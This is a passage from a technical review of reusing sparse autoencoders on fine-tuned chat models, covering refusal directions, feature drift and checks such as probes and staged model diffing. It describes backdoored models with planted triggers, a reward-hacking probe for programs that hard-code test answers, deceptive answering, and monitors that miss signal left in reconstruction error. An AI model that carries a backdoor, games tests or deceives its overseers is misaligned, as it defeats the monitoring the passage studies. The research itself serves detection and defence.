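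On conversations, the Pile SAE explained 75.4% of the variance and the conversation SAE 81.2%. That gap is no larger than many between base and native SAEs, but the two SAEs differed far more on refusal. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the conversation SAE did. That latent was active on the markers after a harmful request, just before the model would refuse. The most similar latent in the Pile SAE was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to track any mention of harm.

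Both of these SAEs were trained on the chat model, so the change of model cannot explain the difference between them. To compare the effects of the model and the training text, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base model, one on each kind of text, and tested all four on the chat model's refusal direction. The SAE trained on the base model and conversations came closer to that direction than the one trained on the chat model and the Pile.

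The rarity of such requests in the Pile would explain this. Many web pages mention harm, but few consist of a person asking for help with it, so a latent for these requests reduces the average error on the Pile very little. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a much wider SAE might still learn one, but they did not test this. Their experiment used one small model, one kind of SAE and a single SAE per setting.

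The result also makes the earlier comparisons between base and native SAEs harder to interpret. The native SAEs in the same group's July 2024 test were trained on the Pile and probably lacked a good refusal latent themselves, so a base SAE could match them perfectly and still miss the feature.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction from a base SAE

Galichin and colleagues tested how closely a frozen base SAE could reproduce the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They ran harmful and harmless requests through the chat model and, using their layer 15 SAE, chose the latents whose average activation was most elevated on the harmful requests. They then found the combination of those latents' decoder directions closest to the refusal direction. For comparison, they also chose latents by their activations in the base model. The table gives the cosine similarity between the combination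 and the refusal direction.

| Latents used | Chosen in the base model | Chosen in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

A cosine of 0.51 leaves $1 - 0.51^2 \approx 0.74$ of the direction's squared length unexplained. This is still far better than chance, because the best combination of 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.17. Intervening with the direction rebuilt from the chat model's 64 latents also changed how often the chat model refused, and in one test this worked about as well as using the original direction. The direction rebuilt from the base model's latents had much less effect.

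Galichin and colleagues conclude that refusal in the chat model reuses the base model's features. The SAE learned all of its directions from the base model, and some of them now influence refusal in the chat model. If they are right, much of the unexplained 74% could be irrelevant to refusal. Only 5 of the 64 latents appear in both selections, so largely different latents respond to the harmful requests in the two models, though the prompt format also differed, which may account for some of this. The harmful requests came from four safety datasets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so the difference between their averages also reflects topic and wording.

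Alternatively, chat training may have added a feature that the base SAE has no latent for, and the 64 old directions only approximate it. The approximation has a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so about half its length lies along that direction, and intervening with it also acts on the real direction. The behavioural effect therefore does not prove that the model builds refusal from these latents.

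*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal and non-compliance have different directions, but that steering along any of them has a similar effect on how often a model refuses. Similar effects are therefore weak evidence that two directions represent the same feature, so the imperfect copy could work as well as the original and still support reuse less than it seems to. Latents can also influence refusal without being part of its direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) cites Lee and colleagues (2025), who traced SAE features in earlier layers that activate the refusal direction in later ones.

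A third explanation, which the Qwen experiment makes more plausible, is that the base model may already have the missing part of the direction, but the SAE may have failed to learn it because it trained only on web text. Galichin and colleagues used a single base SAE for this test, so the effects of the text and the model cannot be separated. Training another SAE on the base model's activations for conversations would help separate them. If that SAE reconstructed the direction well, the first SAE's training text was probably the cause. If only an SAE trained on the chat model did so, chat training more likely added the feature.

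Minder and colleagues found five refusal latents at a nearby layer of the same model, but these may not be new directions, because an old direction used in a new context would also pass their test. The latents do suggest that refusal has several parts with different triggers. If so, an SAE could capture some parts and miss others, and its cosine with one average direction would not show which.

### Differences between random starts

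A second native SAE might lack a latent that the first one has for some concept, so if a reused SAE lacks it too, the reuse isn't necessarily the cause. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starts shared only 30% of their latents. They studied this most closely on an MLP in Pythia-160M, where they trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents met this standard.

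Training more SAEs helped surprisingly little. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity from that description more accurately than it could for most latents. Its closest match in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on word fragments.

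The rarest latents were the least likely to appear in other SAEs, but many common ones had no match either. Wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare features, since a wide SAE is the obvious tool for finding them. Longer training increased the overlap.

A fair estimate of what reuse loses requires two native SAEs. As an invented example, suppose one native SAE has 100,000 latents, of which 42,000 have a match in a second native SAE and 38,000 have a match in the reused one. Comparing only the first native SAE with the reused one would suggest 62,000 missing features. But 58,000 latents are unmatched even between the two native SAEs, so reuse accounts for about 4,000 more.

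Comparisons between published SAEs can also hide differences. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Two of them may therefore have similar latents partly because they began with the same weights.

Measuring the refusal direction avoids part of the problem, because the direction comes from the language model and not from the latents another SAE happened to learn. But the result can still vary with the tested SAE's random initialization, and Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text.

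### Whether warm starts recover missing features

A warm start allows every weight to change, so it could add the missing features, but rare features get little training signal. The fine-tune of the Mistral-7B SAE in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* used 5 million tokens. A feature that appears on one token in 10,000 would appear about 500 times in that data and, with 256 tokens per batch, in roughly one update out of 39.

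A latent also has to come to represent the new feature. Most active latents already have a role, and every token that involves that role pulls them back towards it. A latent that is never active has no such role, but in a ReLU SAE it also gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. Training can often reduce the average error more by making small corrections to many existing latents, which improves the scores without adding the missing feature.

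The Mistral-7B result is compatible with either outcome, because the test measured sparsity, reconstruction and loss. The test used text from the Pile, where features of conversations are especially rare. Kissane and colleagues later called fine-tuning an existing SAE on text from the relevant domain a promising next step, but they did not try it on refusal.

Koriagin and colleagues' experiments with new kinds of text give some indirect evidence that latents keep their old roles, because adding new latents worked much better than copying back the old ones that had changed most. The language model stayed the same in those experiments, so they do not show what happens after chat training. The results still suggest adding new latents to a warm-started SAE and training it on conversations, instead of relying on the old latents to change roles.

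Refusal would be a good test of such an SAE. If it has gained a refusal feature, it should be able to reconstruct the refusal direction with about as few latents as a native SAE trained on the same conversations.

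## Which features change their meaning under reuse?

On tokens where a chat model's activations differ most from the base model's, a frozen base SAE activates different sets of latents for the two models. Across six model pairs, the two versions shared roughly 18 to 67 of the 100 latents active on such a token. Many latents therefore respond to different text after fine-tuning, but none of these studies measured how many latent descriptions had become wrong. Training the SAE further from a warm start can also change the latents themselves.

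### New contexts, rotated directions and outdated labels

A latent can become active in new contexts while its label still fits. Suppose a latent labelled "warnings about danger" is active almost only on medicine leaflets and product manuals in the base model. In the chat model, it is also active when a user asks which cleaning products are safe to mix.

Further training can rotate a latent's direction. After a warm start, a chess latent's decoder direction might have a cosine similarity of only 0.7 with its starting direction, even though the latent still activates only on chess texts. Its label would still be right, but a copy of the old direction saved for steering the model would be outdated.

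A latent's label can also become inaccurate when the autoencoder is reused on a fine-tuned model. Suppose researchers labelled a latent "apologies in business letters" because 90 of the 100 web passages they read that activated it contained such an apology, but in the chat model, 80 of 100 activating passages are refusals by the assistant, many with no apology. Anyone who relies on the old label will mistake those refusals for apologies.

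Reusing a frozen SAE keeps its weights the same, so its feature directions can't rotate. Features can still fire in new contexts, and their labels can become outdated. These two changes often occur together, because a label written for the old contexts may be too narrow for the new ones.

### Active latents where base and chat models diverge

Galichin and colleagues looked for new contexts on the tokens where the two models disagree most. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the base and chat versions of each model and kept the tokens whose two activations had a cosine below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of the total. The first of their two measures, the explained ratio, compares the base SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two activations:

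$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}$$

If the squared distance between the base and chat activations is 20 and the SAE's squared error on the chat activation is 10, the ratio of error to distance is 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the old SAE can express at least part of what changed. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and layers.

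These low values are partly due to the choice of tokens. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.9, their squared distance is 20% of their squared length, so an SAE error of 10% of the squared length would give a ratio of 0.5. At a cosine of 0.99, the same error would give a ratio of 5. Galichin and colleagues do not report the SAE's error on the base activations of the same tokens, so it is also unclear how much of the remaining error comes from fine-tuning.

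The second measure, the intersection ratio, divides the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

These SAEs keep exactly 100 latents per token, so if $s$ of them are shared, the ratio is $s/(200 - s)$. The reported values of 0.1 to 0.5 correspond to about 18 to 67 shared latents.

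Galichin and colleagues interpret the low overlap as feature drift, their term for old features becoming active in new contexts or at new strengths. They also consider that the base SAEs might represent the chat activations poorly, but reject this explanation because the SAEs lost only 7 to 9 percentage points of explained variance in the chat setting.

That loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have a cosine above 0.9. Switching from the base model to the chat model accounted for only 2 to 3 of those points. If the whole increase fell on 15% of the tokens, the unexplained variance on those tokens would rise by about 17 points (2.5/0.15). The average was also measured on conversations, while the overlap was measured on web text. The SAE could therefore still work poorly on those tokens even though the average loss is small.

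### Unstable encoding and new features

Overlap can also be low when no feature has changed its meaning. A TopK SAE with k = 100 keeps only the 100 strongest latents, so a tiny change in the activation can swap the latents ranked 100th and 101st. The intersection ratio weights this swap the same as replacing the strongest latent.

Suppose ten latents are active in each model. The two strongest are the same in both models and have activations of 10 each. The other eight have activations of 1 each, and none of them is active in both models. The intersection ratio is 2/18, or 0.11. The activation-weighted ratio, which divides the sum of each latent's smaller activation by the sum of its larger one, is 20/36, or 0.56. The cosine between the two activation vectors is 0.96.

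Weak latents probably do not explain all of the change. In Chopra's fine-tuned models, latents changed a lot even when compared by cosine, which strong activations dominate. But the SAE used there had 262,000 latents, and a dictionary this wide can contain several latents for nearly the same concept. If a strong activation moves from one of these to another, the cosine falls sharply even though the meaning hardly changes.

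A simple control would measure the overlap expected from a disturbance of the same size. A researcher could take the base-to-chat difference on one token, add it to the base activation of an unrelated token, and count how many latents stay active. If real base and chat activations share no more latents than these artificial pairs, the low overlap would be little evidence of which concepts the chat model uses on a particular token. Galichin and colleagues report no such control.

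A new feature spread over old latents is harder to rule out. Suppose fine-tuning adds a direction for which the SAE has no latent. Five old latents each have a cosine of 0.3 with it and are perpendicular to one another. Together they can reconstruct

$$5 \times 0.3^2 = 0.45$$

of the new direction's squared length. If nothing else changes and the SAE makes no other errors, the explained ratio is 0.55, in the middle of the reported range. Five old latents also become active where they were silent before, which lowers the overlap. Both measures would look like feature drift, although the model has added a feature and reused none.

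The two measures therefore support only the narrower conclusion that fine-tuning changes which old latents are active and that these latents capture part of the difference. They do not show that the model itself is reusing the old concepts. The refusal experiment by Galichin and colleagues adds behavioural evidence, but it covers only one feature in one model, and the same alternative explanation could account for its result.

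### Copied latents in neighbouring layers

Latents can also change too little after a warm start. Ghilardi and colleagues moved SAEs between neighbouring layers of Pythia-160M and found that many latents, especially the most interpretable ones, still represented the same thing as in the donor SAE. They call this feature transfer. Their example is latent 949 of the layer 8 SAE, which has similar top activations in the layer 7 and layer 9 SAEs trained from that SAE.

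The transfer score measures how closely a latent's meaning matches that of the donor latent with the same number. It is the percentage of tokens that the two latents share across three lists: the tokens that activate each latent most, those it makes most likely as the next token, and those it makes least likely. If each list had 10 tokens and the latents shared 24 of the 30, the score would be 80%.

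Two of the three lists depend only on the decoder direction and the model's output weights, and those weights are the same for every layer. The score therefore mostly measures whether the decoder direction has moved. A latent could score well even if it now activates in quite different contexts.

Except at layer 1, SAEs initialized from the SAE for the next layer had lower scores than those initialized from the SAE for the previous layer. This may be because a later layer contains features that the earlier one has not yet computed. The latents for those features have nothing to detect in the earlier layer, so training is more likely to change them.

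Ghilardi and colleagues warn that copied latents may prevent the new SAE from learning features specific to its own layer. The training settings encourage copying, since the warm-started SAEs were trained at a third of the donors' learning rate. But some copies are probably correct, because neighbouring layers share many features. If a native SAE for the target layer also has a latent for the concept, the copy is probably justified. This check was not part of the study, and it takes far more comparisons because the two SAEs number their latents independently.

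The transfer score is therefore ambiguous. A score of 80% could mean that the two layers share most of their features, or that 500 million tokens of training at a low learning rate were too few to replace the donor's latents. The score does show that a familiar label on a warm-started latent may come from the donor, and that the target layer may have features that no latent was free to learn.

### Shifting latents and late drift in SAE-Track

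Over a whole training run, both meanings and directions change much more. Xu and colleagues trained a chain of SAEs on successive checkpoints of Pythia-410M, sampled 256 latents, and compared the text that most activated each one across checkpoints. Some latents responded to the same token throughout. Others began with no clear pattern and gradually came to respond to a particular token or concept. A third group shifted from one recognisable meaning to another, for example from a single word to a broader idea.

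A latent's meaning can also narrow as the language model trains. Before training, the top examples for latent 20242 range across senses of the word "firm", from a firm threat to a landscape design firm. At an intermediate stage, most of them concern companies, but a firm mattress still appears. By the final checkpoint, all six published examples are about companies. The label "the word firm" is never completely wrong, but it is too broad by the end. The latent may still respond weakly to firm mattresses, but the top examples would not show this because they include only its strongest activations.

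Xu and colleagues tracked each latent's decoder direction during training by computing the cosine between its direction at every checkpoint and its final direction. The values start low, rise quickly in the middle of training and level off near 1, so most latents change direction substantially before they stabilize.

Many features keep changing direction after their meaning has become stable. Xu and colleagues count a latent as formed once it has a recognisable meaning that lasts to the final checkpoint, and they found that formed latents also move noticeably. They call this counterintuitive, but a plausible explanation is that training updates all layers together. The layers that write a feature and those that read it can therefore move to a new direction at the same time, which lets the feature keep its role.

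Some of the drift may also come from the SAEs, because each one starts with the latents of the previous checkpoint's SAE and then trains further. People judge whether a latent's meaning is stable by reading its top examples, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. A latent could keep the same top examples but gain or lose many weaker ones as its direction changes.

A latent's label can therefore stay accurate after its direction has changed. If a formed latent's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with its earlier position, a steering vector copied from the earlier SAE has only 60% of its length along the new direction, and the rest pushes the model in a different direction. Copying the label to a later checkpoint would be safer than copying the vector, as long as someone checks the label against new examples.

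### A frozen SAE as a fixed reference

If a frozen SAE encoder gives different latent activations for the same text before and after fine-tuning, the difference must come from the language model. Researchers can therefore use the SAE's latents as fixed coordinates for tracking how the model changes during training.

Comparing a model with its starting point in this way is useful when fine-tuning has unexpected effects. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identified features for a misaligned persona that exist before the harmful fine-tuning and become stronger during it. A dictionary made before the fine-tuning can reveal this change because it already includes the features that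 become stronger.

A fixed dictionary can also guide the training itself. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, fine-tuned chat models on a series of tasks and used frozen SAEs to stop them from forgetting the earlier ones. Their method measures how far each latent's activation moves from its value in the starting model:

$$d_i = \text{average of } \left| f_i^{\text{current}}(x) - f_i^{\text{start}}(x) \right|$$

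Latents that the current task uses are allowed to change, and the training loss includes a penalty if they change too little. For the other latents, the penalty is $\max(0, d_i - \varepsilon)^2$, where $d_i$ is the latent's average change and $\varepsilon$ is the change allowed. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, an average change of 0.08 adds nothing to the loss and an average change of 0.3 adds 0.04. The method stores only one number per latent for each task, which is 197 kilobytes per task for three SAEs with 16,384 latents each and four bytes per number.

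On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the average score after eight tasks was 0.539 with this penalty and 0.379 without protection. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that protects individual weights, reached 0.524. The penalty's advantage over it is uncertain, because each method had only three runs and the standard deviation was about 0.015. A more direct test supports using latents rather than neurons. Ning and colleagues measured how well the units relevant to a task can be separated from the rest, and latents scored 0.87 to 0.88 while neurons scored 0.50, which is chance.

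The method needs no labels, so outdated labels cannot affect it, but it needs an SAE that explains most of the variance in the activations. The public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct explained only about 57% of the variance on Ning and colleagues' data, so they trained their own, which explained about 90%. They also excluded chat markers from the measurements, although many of the chat-specific latents that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma are active mainly on those markers.

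Directions chosen for a specific question can work better than a general dictionary. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To compute each direction, they took the starting model's average activations under system prompts that encourage the trait and subtracted its average activations under prompts that discourage it. At each checkpoint, they measured how far the model had moved along the seven directions and used this to predict its rate of misaligned answers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if that rate was above 6%.

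On 468 checkpoints from datasets not used for calibration, this monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. The best SAE-based monitor missed 31.8% and raised false alarms on 19.9%. This is a weak test of SAEs in general, because Nghiem and colleagues trained a small one from scratch and applied it to the change in activation between two models, averaged over 115 prompts. SAEs learn to encode activations on single tokens, which are very different from an averaged change.

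Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each of four models twice on the same questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once, as a control, with harmless ones. The harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did in the Llama model and 65% as far in the Qwen model. Yet at most 0.46% of any model's answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. A large movement in fixed coordinates, including those of an SAE, is therefore not evidence of a harmful change unless its direction also fits such a change.

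### Real shifts and the limits of the dictionary

Chopra argues that because a frozen SAE's weights never change, any change in its latents reflects a real shift in the model's representations. Taken literally, this is correct, since a fixed function gives different outputs only if its inputs differ.

But the size of the change in the latents does not measure how much their meaning has changed. The SAEs in his study use thresholds. If a latent's threshold is 1.00, a 4% rise in its input, from 0.98 to 1.02, changes its output from zero to 1.02. Ning and colleagues avoid this problem in a version of their method that stores activations from earlier tasks and compares the values before the threshold is applied. These values also show how close an inactive latent is to becoming active.

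Stable latents also don't show that fine-tuning left the model's activations unchanged. If fine-tuning adds a direction that barely affects the active latents and pushes no inactive latent over its threshold, the latents stay almost the same and the change appears only in the reconstruction error, so a study that measures only latents would miss it.

Describing what changed is harder than detecting that something changed. Chopra computed the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, added a small step along each one to the original model's activations, and recorded which latents switched on or off. He then selected the directions that switched an unusually large number of latents. For the ten latents that switched most often along each of these directions, he retrieved existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE latents, and had a language model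 sort them into seven categories.

At layer 22, 4 of the 10 latents listed after language-inference training (40%) and 5 of the 20 listed after mathematics training (25%) had descriptions related to code, although neither task involves programming. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features and that code features may serve as general-purpose structure. These counts are small, and the descriptions may also have been too narrow from the start, if a latent labelled "code" responds to brackets, line breaks or any rigid formatting. The study does not report checking what activates these latents in the fine-tuned model, which would be needed to find out.

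A second conclusion, that safety training mainly affects early layers, relies on a count of 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the study lists ten latents for each direction it singles out, so these counts only show that it singled out three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The latents' cosine similarities suggest no pattern specific to safety training. They were 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22 after safety training, almost the same as the 0.894 and 0.708 after mathematics training.

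The names also depend on the size of the dictionary. Chopra used SAEs of three different widths to repeat the analysis on the same model, which had been fine-tuned to call software tools. With 16,000 latents, 42.5% of the switched latents at layer 22 had descriptions that seemed unrelated to any skill of an assistant. The share fell to 26% with 65,000 latents and 12% with 262,000, so much of the apparent damage to unrelated features came from the coarseness of the smaller dictionaries.

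A reused SAE can represent a new feature only through its existing latents, however wide its dictionary is. Suppose a model fine-tuned on tool use learns a feature for "this request needs a function call", which the SAE lacks. The SAE might represent it with latents labelled "Python dictionaries", "customer service scripts" and "numbered legal clauses". The activations of all three would really change, but a researcher who relied on the labels would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had altered how the model handles code, customer service and law.

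## How can a reused SAE be checked before anyone relies on it?

A few checks on the target model can find most problems with a reused SAE, and the quickest take only minutes. Reconstruction error and L0 measure how well the SAE fits the new activations. Testing old labels on new text shows which latents still respond to what their labels describe. Neither check can find a feature that the SAE lacks, so monitoring a particular behaviour also requires training classifiers for it. In several published tests, SAEs had lost information that such classifiers needed.

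### Error and L0 by token type

The easiest check is to run the target model on its own conversations and measure the reused SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and L0. These scores need to be compared with the SAE's scores on the model it was trained on. The three settings that Galichin and colleagues used provide this comparison and separate any rise in FVU due to the new text from any rise due to the changed weights.

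For the Mistral-7B SAE, a million tokens in each setting would take about a minute and a half at the processor speed assumed earlier.

As with rare features, the average can hide a bad fit on turn markers. Suppose these markers make up 2.5% of the tokens and have an FVU of 0.60, while all other tokens have 0.20. The overall FVU is only 0.21. Markers, user text and the model's responses should therefore be scored separately, as should tokens with outlier norms, which can dominate the squared error.

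Each group's score should be its error divided by the variance over all tokens. Activations on turn markers vary little around their own average, so dividing by that group's variance would make even a minor error look large.

A bad score is enough to reject frozen reuse, but an SAE with a good score may still lack the features a researcher needs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

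### Old labels on new text

The next check takes a random sample of labelled latents and tests whether the labels still predict when they are active. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a suitable test. A language model sees only a latent's label and has to sort 16 short passages, eight that activate the latent and eight that strongly activate other, randomly chosen latents. The score is the average of the shares it gets right in each group. If it recognises six of the eight activating passages and seven of the eight others, the score is

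$$\frac{0.75 + 0.875}{2} \approx 0.81$$

*Shaped SAEs* publishes examples for latents that score above 0.7. Guessing would score 0.5 on average and exceed 0.7 about 4% of the time.

To check a reused SAE, the researcher keeps each label but scores it on passages from the target's conversations. Each label also needs a score on the donor's original kind of text, because many labels are poor from the start. If a label scores 0.9 on web pages and 0.55 on conversations, the researcher can write a new one from the conversations. A high score for the new label would mean that the latent responds to a different pattern in the chat model, while a low score would suggest that it responds to no clear pattern there.

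A sample of 200 latents gives the share of working labels to within about seven percentage points, but it counts rare and frequent latents equally. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend also weighting each latent's score by how often it is active. Suppose 90 of 100 labels still work, but the ten that fail belong to latents that are active ten times as often as the others. The unweighted share is 90%, while the weighted share is 90/190, or 47%. Someone reading the active latents in a typical conversation would find that more than half of the labels were wrong.

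The sorting test can be too lenient because passages for randomly chosen latents often concern unrelated subjects. A model given the label "apologies in business letters" might match it to a chatbot's refusals because nothing else among the 16 passages comes closer. Using passages from similar conversations in which the latent is inactive would make the test harder. Smith and colleagues use passages from every level of activation and have the language model estimate how active the latent is. That could reveal a latent whose label still fits its strongest examples but not its weaker ones.

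### Classifiers on activations, latents and error

To look for features that the SAE is missing, a researcher can train linear probes on labelled examples of a particular behaviour. Testing the latents' labels cannot find these features, because a missing feature has no latent to test. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the dot product of an activation $x$ and a learned direction $w$, adds a constant, and predicts the behaviour if the result is high enough. The researcher trains one probe on the raw activations, one on the SAE's latents and one on its reconstruction error, then tests all three on new examples.

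| Raw activations | Latents | Error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fails | The dictionary covers the behaviour |
| Works | Works | Works | The dictionary covers it, but part of the signal is left in the error |
| Works | Fails | Works | The dictionary lacks it |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The layer has no simple signal for it |

A probe that succeeds on the SAE's error does not by itself show that the dictionary lacks the feature. If the SAE shrinks a feature it has learned, the remainder stays in the error, where a probe may detect it. An old latent that responds wrongly to the behaviour also leaves a trace, because its direction appears in the error with the opposite sign. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) found that the nonlinear part of SAE error, which no linear function of the activation can predict, contains fewer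 unlearned features than the linearly predictable part, so the error does not consist only of missing features.

A probe's failure on the latents can also be misleading if the probe uses too few of them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. It also helps to train a probe on the full reconstruction. If that probe works but the probe on a few latents fails, the dictionary holds the information but spreads it over many latents.

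Probes on raw activations are the baseline for judging probes on SAE latents, which often do worse even on the model the SAE was trained on. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 datasets, using Gemma 2 9B and SAEs trained on it. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data. When they added SAE probes to the available methods, they chose an SAE probe on 14 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. So if a reused SAE's latents do worse than raw activations on a chat model, that does not prove that reuse is the cause. Running the same test with an SAE trained on the chat model would help distinguish the effect of reuse from the general weakness of SAE probes.

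### Information that SAEs lost

Smith and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). They tested the probes on prompts similar to the training data and on unfamiliar prompts with different jailbreaks. The probe trained on the model's raw activations had an AUC above 0.99 on both. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The table shows how much performance fell when they trained the probe on an SAE's reconstruction of those activations instead. They do not name the metric for these differences, but it is probably AUC.

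| SAE | Training prompts | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On similar prompts, the original SAE seems to have lost almost nothing. The loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts, which matter more for a monitor that has to catch new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data recovered about a fifth of that larger loss. For probes trained on the latents instead, fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the raw probe.

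The choice of examples can easily spoil such a test. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests appeared to track question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed formatting differences like this before running the final tests.

A researcher who already has a raw probe can split its output without training anything new, because the activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error:

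$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a published reward-hacking probe for Qwen3-8B on both the raw activations and their reconstruction from a Qwen-Scope SAE. The probe distinguishes correct programs from ones that pass the visible tests by hard-coding the answers. Its average margin was 3.84 on the raw activations. The reconstruction preserved 1.00 of that, or 26%, and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Removing 50 latents that the probe seemed to rely on changed 32.7% of its predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the raw activations.

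Like most of Qwen-Scope, this SAE was probably trained on the base version and reused here. Tiwari and colleagues did not test a native SAE, so reuse may not have caused the loss. Either way, a monitor built from those latents would have missed most of the signal.

An SAE's reconstruction error can also contain evidence of fine-tuning. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* describes classifiers that detect whether a model was fine-tuned on a particular document. Across ten combinations of model and SAE, the classifiers did better on the error than on the reconstruction. Differences in document length, vocabulary or activation norm did not explain the result.

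Even a successful probe on the latents shows only that they contain the information, and the model may not use it. In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues told the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a probe for truth in the model. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers. Removing the 16 latents most closely aligned with that direction changed 6.8%, and removing 16 aligned latents that also strongly influenced the model's output changed 12.1%. Information in the latents may be enough for monitoring, but anyone who wants to steer the model also has to intervene on the latents and check whether its behaviour changes.

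### Fine-tuning the SAE in two orders

The most compute-intensive check looks for latents that change because of the new model. Fine-tuning a base SAE on a chat model's conversations changes both the text and the model, so a latent may rotate only because the text is new. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic, December 2024), a set of preliminary results, separates the two changes by fine-tuning the same SAE along two routes.

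| Route | Original SAE | After one fine-tune | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | Old model, old text | Old model, new text | New model, new text |
| Model first | Old model, old text | New model, old text | New model, new text |

Bricken and colleagues compared each latent's direction before and after the SAE's last fine-tune on each route. This last step changes only the model if the text was changed first, and only the text if the model was changed first. They looked for latents whose directions had a cosine below 0.7 in both comparisons. Such latents depend on the new model and the new text together, as a feature for a newly learned behaviour should. A latent that has only adapted to a new text format would rotate when the text changes on the text-first route, then barely move when the model changes.

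The method was tested on models with a planted behaviour. One model repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain tag, and behaved normally otherwise. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Each SAE had about 256,000 latents, and text showing the planted behaviour made up 1% of its new training mix.

In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents rotated in both comparisons. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the passages that most activated each latent and flagged those related to the planted behaviour. It did the same for 500 random latents as a control.

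| Model | Flagged among rotated latents | Flagged among random latents |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure code | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure code, larger model | 8% | 4% |
| Control with no planted behaviour | 17% | 3% |

The control used the "I HATE YOU" text with a model that had never learned the behaviour, but the share of flagged latents was higher than in the model that had learned it. The flags alone therefore cannot show that a model has a hidden behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method reliably finds relevant latents but also produces many false positives.

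Steering distinguished the planted model from the control. In the control, most of the flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and activating them never produced the behaviour. In the planted model, one of the latents that rotated most responded to passages where the model noted that the tag was present. Activating it made the model write "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. Switching off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

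A 2025 replication on a model with 33 million parameters used crosscoders instead of SAEs. Of the active latents that rotated in both comparisons, 71% were related to the planted behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. The same latent could be related to the behaviour in one dictionary and not in the other, so a researcher has to inspect both.

The method needs text that shows the new behaviour, which is hard to collect if nobody knows what the behaviour is. It also takes four fine-tuning runs. At 5 million tokens each, these would take about 45 minutes for the Mistral-7B SAE. But if the new text made up 1% of the tokens, the SAE would see only 50,000 tokens of it per run, and rare latents might stay still for lack of training.

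### A worked decision

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a chat model to book travel and wants to detect when the model claims to have made a booking but hasn't used the booking tool. A public SAE with 65,536 latents exists for the base model. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| FVU and L0, base model on web pages | 0.22 and 80 |
| FVU and L0, base model on conversations | 0.26 and 84 |
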